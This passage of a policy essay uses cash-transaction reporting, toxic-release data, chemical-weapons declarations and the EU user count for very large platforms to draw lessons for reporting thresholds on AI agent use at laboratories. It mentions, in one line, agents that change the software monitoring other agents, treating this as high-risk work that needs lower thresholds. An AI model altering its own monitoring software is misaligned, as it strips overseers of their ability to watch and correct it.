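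The easiest way to avoid a report is to split the money, for example by depositing $18,000 as $9,000 on each of two days. Lawyers call this structuring, and Congress made it a crime in 1986. Under the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a person who splits a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the report faces up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. In 1987 the Treasury also began requiring banks to add up all the cash one person moves in a day, including at different branches.

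People still split their deposits to avoid the reports. According to GAO, financial institutions reported more than 900,000 suspected cases of structuring a year from 2019 to 2023. Not all of these people were hiding a crime. Many bank representatives told GAO that some customers cancel or break up a large transaction because they don't want to give their personal details. Officials at most of the law enforcement agencies GAO interviewed said criminals change their behavior to avoid the reports, and many said this makes them easier to catch in other ways.

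The crime of structuring caused its own problems because it applies even when the money is legal. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), from the inspector general who oversees the US tax agency, found that the money was legal in 91% of the 278 investigations where it could determine the source. The owners included jewelers, restaurants and gas stations. Investigators usually seized the money based only on the pattern of deposits, without first questioning the owner. In 54 cases the owner gave a reasonable explanation, and investigators mostly seem not to have checked it. The tax agency stopped pursuing most legal-source cases in 2014 and later invited about 1,800 owners to ask for their money back.

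The rule for adding up transactions has been hard to follow. Some banks record the name of anyone who brings in $500, in case that person comes back with more, while three large banks told GAO that they collect names only above $10,000. The combined reports can also be unwieldy. One bank had seen reports listing more than 750 people and businesses, and investigators complained that such reports may mix unrelated transactions.

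Inflation has lowered the real value of the $10,000 reporting threshold. Ten thousand dollars in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023 money, so the rule now applies to transactions about a seventh as large in real terms as it did originally. The number of reports rose from 12.9 million in 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023. GAO calculated that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

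Law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4% of the 167 million cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. In 2023, when GAO could also count reports opened in most agencies' internal systems, the share was less than 3%. IRS criminal investigators, one of the few groups that track how many cases begin with these reports, started about 35 a year from them.

These figures understate how useful the reports are, because a database can be valuable even if nobody reads most of it. The IRS (2026) says its investigators search the cash reports more than 860,000 times a year. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91% of agencies considered the reports important, though 90% could have used reports of suspicious activity instead.

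This makes the level hard to change. Doubling it from $10,000 to $20,000 would have removed 65% of the reports filed in 2023. But agencies open more reports for amounts of $20,000 or less than for larger amounts, because there are so many of them, and an estimated 76% of agencies thought a higher level would hurt their work. Congress told the Treasury to review the level by January 2022. In September 2026 the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee was still asking for the results, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. A bill in Congress would raise the level to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years.

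FinCEN can also temporarily lower the reporting threshold in a particular area. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes an order that requires check cashers, money transmitters and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions from $1,000. Each order lasts at most 180 days, though FinCEN has kept renewing them since early 2025. FinCEN expects some people to split transactions to stay below the new threshold and encourages businesses to report those transactions.

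### The Toxics Release Inventory

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986 to show people which chemicals nearby factories were releasing. Plants that cross a reporting threshold send their figures to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes them. Crossing the threshold does not trigger an inspection or a limit on releases, so the program depends on publicity.

The threshold depends on how much of a chemical a plant handles, while the report covers how much it releases, a difference that matters for any usage metric. The level also depends on what the plant does with the chemical. A factory that processes 20,000 pounds of a solvent into its products and uses another 9,000 pounds to clean its machines handles 29,000 pounds, but it reports nothing because each amount is below the level for that use.

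A plant that drops just below the reporting threshold disappears from the data, which can make pollution seem to fall much faster than it does. Suppose ten plants each use 11,000 pounds of a cleaning solvent a year and release 1,000 pounds. Five of them then cut both amounts by 10%, so they use 9,900 pounds each and stop reporting. Actual releases have fallen by 5%, from 10,000 pounds to 9,500, but reported releases have fallen by half. A small improvement or a slow year could cause this without any plant intending it.

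Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know*, used data from Massachusetts to estimate how reporting thresholds affect the conclusions people draw from pollution data. Misleading conclusions are a serious problem because researchers, regulators and the public use the data to judge whether companies are polluting less.

Changing a reporting threshold distorts the trend too. In slides for the EPA, Bennear noted that the agency lowered the threshold for mercury to 10 pounds in 2000 and for lead to 100 pounds in 2001. Many plants then had to report these metals for the first time, so reported mercury could jump even if nobody was using more of it.

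Reported releases have fallen sharply since the late 1980s, and the EPA has called the program tremendously successful. But Kraft, Abel and Stephan point out in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004) that the fall is easier to document than to explain. New regulations, economic conditions and decisions at a few large plants can all change the national total. Many plants estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and their methods differ. For most of the program's early years, the public figures gave only total pounds, so a pound of a mild irritant counted as much as a pound of a potent poison.

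### Chemical Weapons Convention declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires plants to declare chemicals that could be used in weapons. It sorts them into three lists, called schedules, by their danger and commercial use. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and related substances with little or no other use. The OPCW, the international organization that carries out the convention, explains in *Controlled Chemicals* that Schedule 3 includes phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which armies have used as weapons but which manufacturers also need for plastics.

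Many chemicals have one level for declarations and a higher one for inspections. NACWC's *Thresholds*, from India's national authority for the convention, puts the inspection level at generally ten times the declaration level:

| Chemical | Declaration above | Inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, most tightly controlled | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
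| Schedule 2, ingredients | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The unlisted chemicals are there because a plant that makes them could often switch to making something more dangerous.

Plants send their declarations to a national authority, which passes them to the OPCW. For listed chemicals, they have to declare what they plan to make next year as well as what they made last year. NACWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* adds that if a plant's plans increase, the OPCW must be told at least five days before the extra work begins. In Britain, according to guidance from the UK government (2025), a site that expects to stay below the Schedule 3 level has to say so explicitly, so a missing declaration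 can't be mistaken for a low figure.

Inspectors mainly check whether the declaration is accurate and whether the site's activities comply with the convention, according to earlier UK government guidance (2016). A site above the Schedule 2 inspection level gets its first visit within a year of its first declaration. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department says investigations can also take place whenever there is doubt.

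The levels still leave gaps. NACWC's *Threshold List of Chemicals under Schedule-3* applies the 30-tonne level to each chemical separately, and only chemicals above it count toward the 200-tonne inspection threshold. A site could make 29 tonnes each of seven Schedule 3 chemicals, 203 tonnes in all, without declaring any production. Diluted chemicals can also go undeclared. Mixtures containing 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical need no production declaration, according to the Walloon government's *Schedule 3 products*, so 150 tonnes of a 29% mixture could contain 43.5 undeclared tonnes. Anyone designing a threshold can learn from these gaps, whether or not any company has exploited them.

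The broadest category can also contain most of the facilities. In the latest year of a chart published by NACWC, India had 655 declared facilities, 574 of which made only unlisted chemicals. Inspectors who treated all facilities alike would make nearly nine-tenths of their visits to plants where a weapons program is only a general possibility.

### Counting Zalando's users

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on "very large online platforms", including risk assessments and closer oversight. A platform qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which the law firm SKW Schwarz equates to about 10% of the population. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the count is averaged over six months, which reduces the effect of short spikes in use.

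Even a simple-sounding count of users can be disputed, as the German fashion retailer Zalando did in court. In early 2023 the company reported about 83.3 million monthly users, according to Courthouse News. Zalando sells its own stock and also lets other companies sell through its website. It argued that only the second business made it a platform, and that only about 30 million users should count.

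The EU's General Court accepted the first part of this argument, that Zalando is an online platform only where other companies sell through it, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. But it ruled against Zalando on the number of users. The company had based its figure of 30 million on the value of outside sellers' sales, RTÉ reported. In effect, it counted about 36% of its users. A shopper who looks at outside sellers' shoes and then buys a pair from Zalando has seen those sellers' offers without adding to their sales.

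Zalando couldn't tell which of its users had seen those offers. The court reasoned that the European Commission was therefore entitled to count all 83 million, as quoted by Euronews (2025). Zalando said it would appeal.

The Commission also had to decide what counts as one platform. *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025), a judgment of the EU General Court, records that the Commission designated Amazon's store as a single platform, although it has separate websites for France, Germany, Spain, Italy and other countries. If each website had counted separately, a company could have stayed below 45 million users by opening more of them.

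### Lessons for AI usage

**A threshold needs a defined unit and a rule for unclear records.** Zalando's two figures came from the same website, and a laboratory could produce a similar gap by counting agents in different ways. The court's solution would work well here. Suppose the threshold is 20,000 research agents, and a laboratory runs 40,000 agents but claims that only 12,000 do research. If it can't use its logs to separate those from agents that do office work, the agency should count all 40,000 until the laboratory can show which ones do research. This would give the laboratory a reason to label its agents properly.

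**Riskier work should have lower thresholds.** The chemical weapons rules allow inspections above 10 kilograms of one chemical but only above 200 tonnes of a less dangerous one, a 20,000-fold difference. Totals in the early toxics data, by contrast, were based on weight regardless of danger. For AI, the lowest thresholds should apply to agents that choose experiments or change the software that monitors other agents.

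**Reports should combine related entities but also list each one separately.** The Treasury's rule on same-day transactions and the Commission's treatment of Amazon both prevent the simplest ways of splitting activity to stay under a threshold. The cash reports with 750 names show how a total can become useless, so a laboratory with agents at six affiliates should report the total and all six figures. The rule should also avoid the gap in Schedule 3, where amounts below one level don't count toward the next. If affiliates with fewer than 1,000 agents were left out, a company could run 999 agents at each of twenty affiliates and none would count toward its total.

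**Punishing evasion requires care.** A ban on splitting agents among companies to avoid a report would be reasonable, but many changes that lower a usage figure have ordinary causes. A laboratory may hand work to a contractor because the contractor is cheaper. The tax agency's investigators went wrong when they treated a pattern of transactions as proof. An AI agency should first ask for an explanation, and penalize a laboratory only when it has evidence that the laboratory meant to avoid reporting, such as written instructions for staff to move agents before the reporting date.

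Companies should stay in the data after their usage falls below the reporting threshold. Otherwise, a small drop at one laboratory could look like a large fall in automated research, as happens with data on toxic releases. There are so few frontier laboratories that losing even one would change the total a lot. A short statement that usage is below the threshold, like the one Britain requires from chemical plants, would take almost no effort.

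**The law should index the threshold automatically.** Inflation cut the real value of the $10,000 cash threshold about sevenfold in 51 years. At the recent rate of growth in capacity for running agents, a threshold set at a fixed number of agents would become as outdated in about 16 months. A duty to review the threshold is not enough, because the Treasury's review of the cash threshold is more than four years late. Where a threshold should rise with the industry, the law should set both the formula and the date of each adjustment. FinCEN's border orders suggest a useful exception, in which an agency could lower the threshold for one laboratory for six months after a serious incident. However, the repeated renewals of those orders show how a temporary rule can become routine.

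**Inspections should back up the reports.** A chemical plant must file a declaration at one level and becomes open to inspection at a higher one, when inspectors can compare the declaration with the site. Inspectors therefore usually know about a plant before it is large enough to visit. For AI, a laboratory might start reporting at 1,000 agents and become open to inspection at 10,000. Inspections should also be possible below the higher level when a report looks wrong, as in Hong Kong's guidance.

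**The recipient needs enough staff and a way to judge its own work.** Ten laboratories that reported monthly would send an AI agency 120 reports a year, not 20.9 million, and a small team could read every one. But reading them is only useful if the agency acts on what it reads. GAO found that FinCEN had no performance goals specific to cash reports and did not evaluate the rules using its data on which reports investigators opened. An AI agency should record what it did with each report, including whether the report led to a question, a visit or a change at the laboratory. After two years, it could stop asking for the figures that nobody had used.

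### Where the comparison breaks down

Agent runs are much easier to copy, divide and move than chemicals. A company needs a second plant, with its own tanks, deliveries and workers, to split 400 tonnes of a chemical between two sites, but a laboratory may need only a second account to split 10,000 agents between two companies. A laboratory can also replace ten agents with one that does the same work, while a company can't replace ten tonnes of phosgene with one tonne that does the same work.

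This makes inspections harder too. Inspectors who visit a chemical plant two weeks after it stops production may still find equipment, stock and residue, but a laboratory that stopped its agents two weeks earlier may have only logs of their activity. Chips are the closest equivalent to a chemical plant, because a laboratory can't copy them or easily hide a large number, but they can switch from running agents to training a model in minutes.

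Another difference is who files the report. A bank reports its customers' cash and usually gains little by hiding a deposit. A laboratory would be reporting on itself, as chemical plants and websites do. For laboratories that rent their chips, the cloud provider could send the agency its own figures, as a bank does. This wouldn't work as well for Google, which runs its models on its own chips.

The link between amount and harm is also weaker for AI agents than for chemicals. Twice as much phosgene can poison roughly twice as many people, but doubling the number of agents may speed up research a lot or hardly at all. Agent counts are more like cash deposits, since a large deposit gives investigators a place to look but isn't proof of a crime. Cash reporting works despite this because investigators usually search the reports with a suspect already in mind, whereas an alert about automated research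 would have to prompt the investigation itself.

Finally, there are too few frontier AI laboratories to study the effects of a threshold as other fields have. Kraft and colleagues could compare 11,353 industrial facilities over six years, and GAO could calculate how many of 20.9 million reports a different threshold would have removed. An AI agency would have perhaps ten companies to study, all changing quickly, so even a careful agency might not discover that its threshold had distorted the trend until the trend had already changed.
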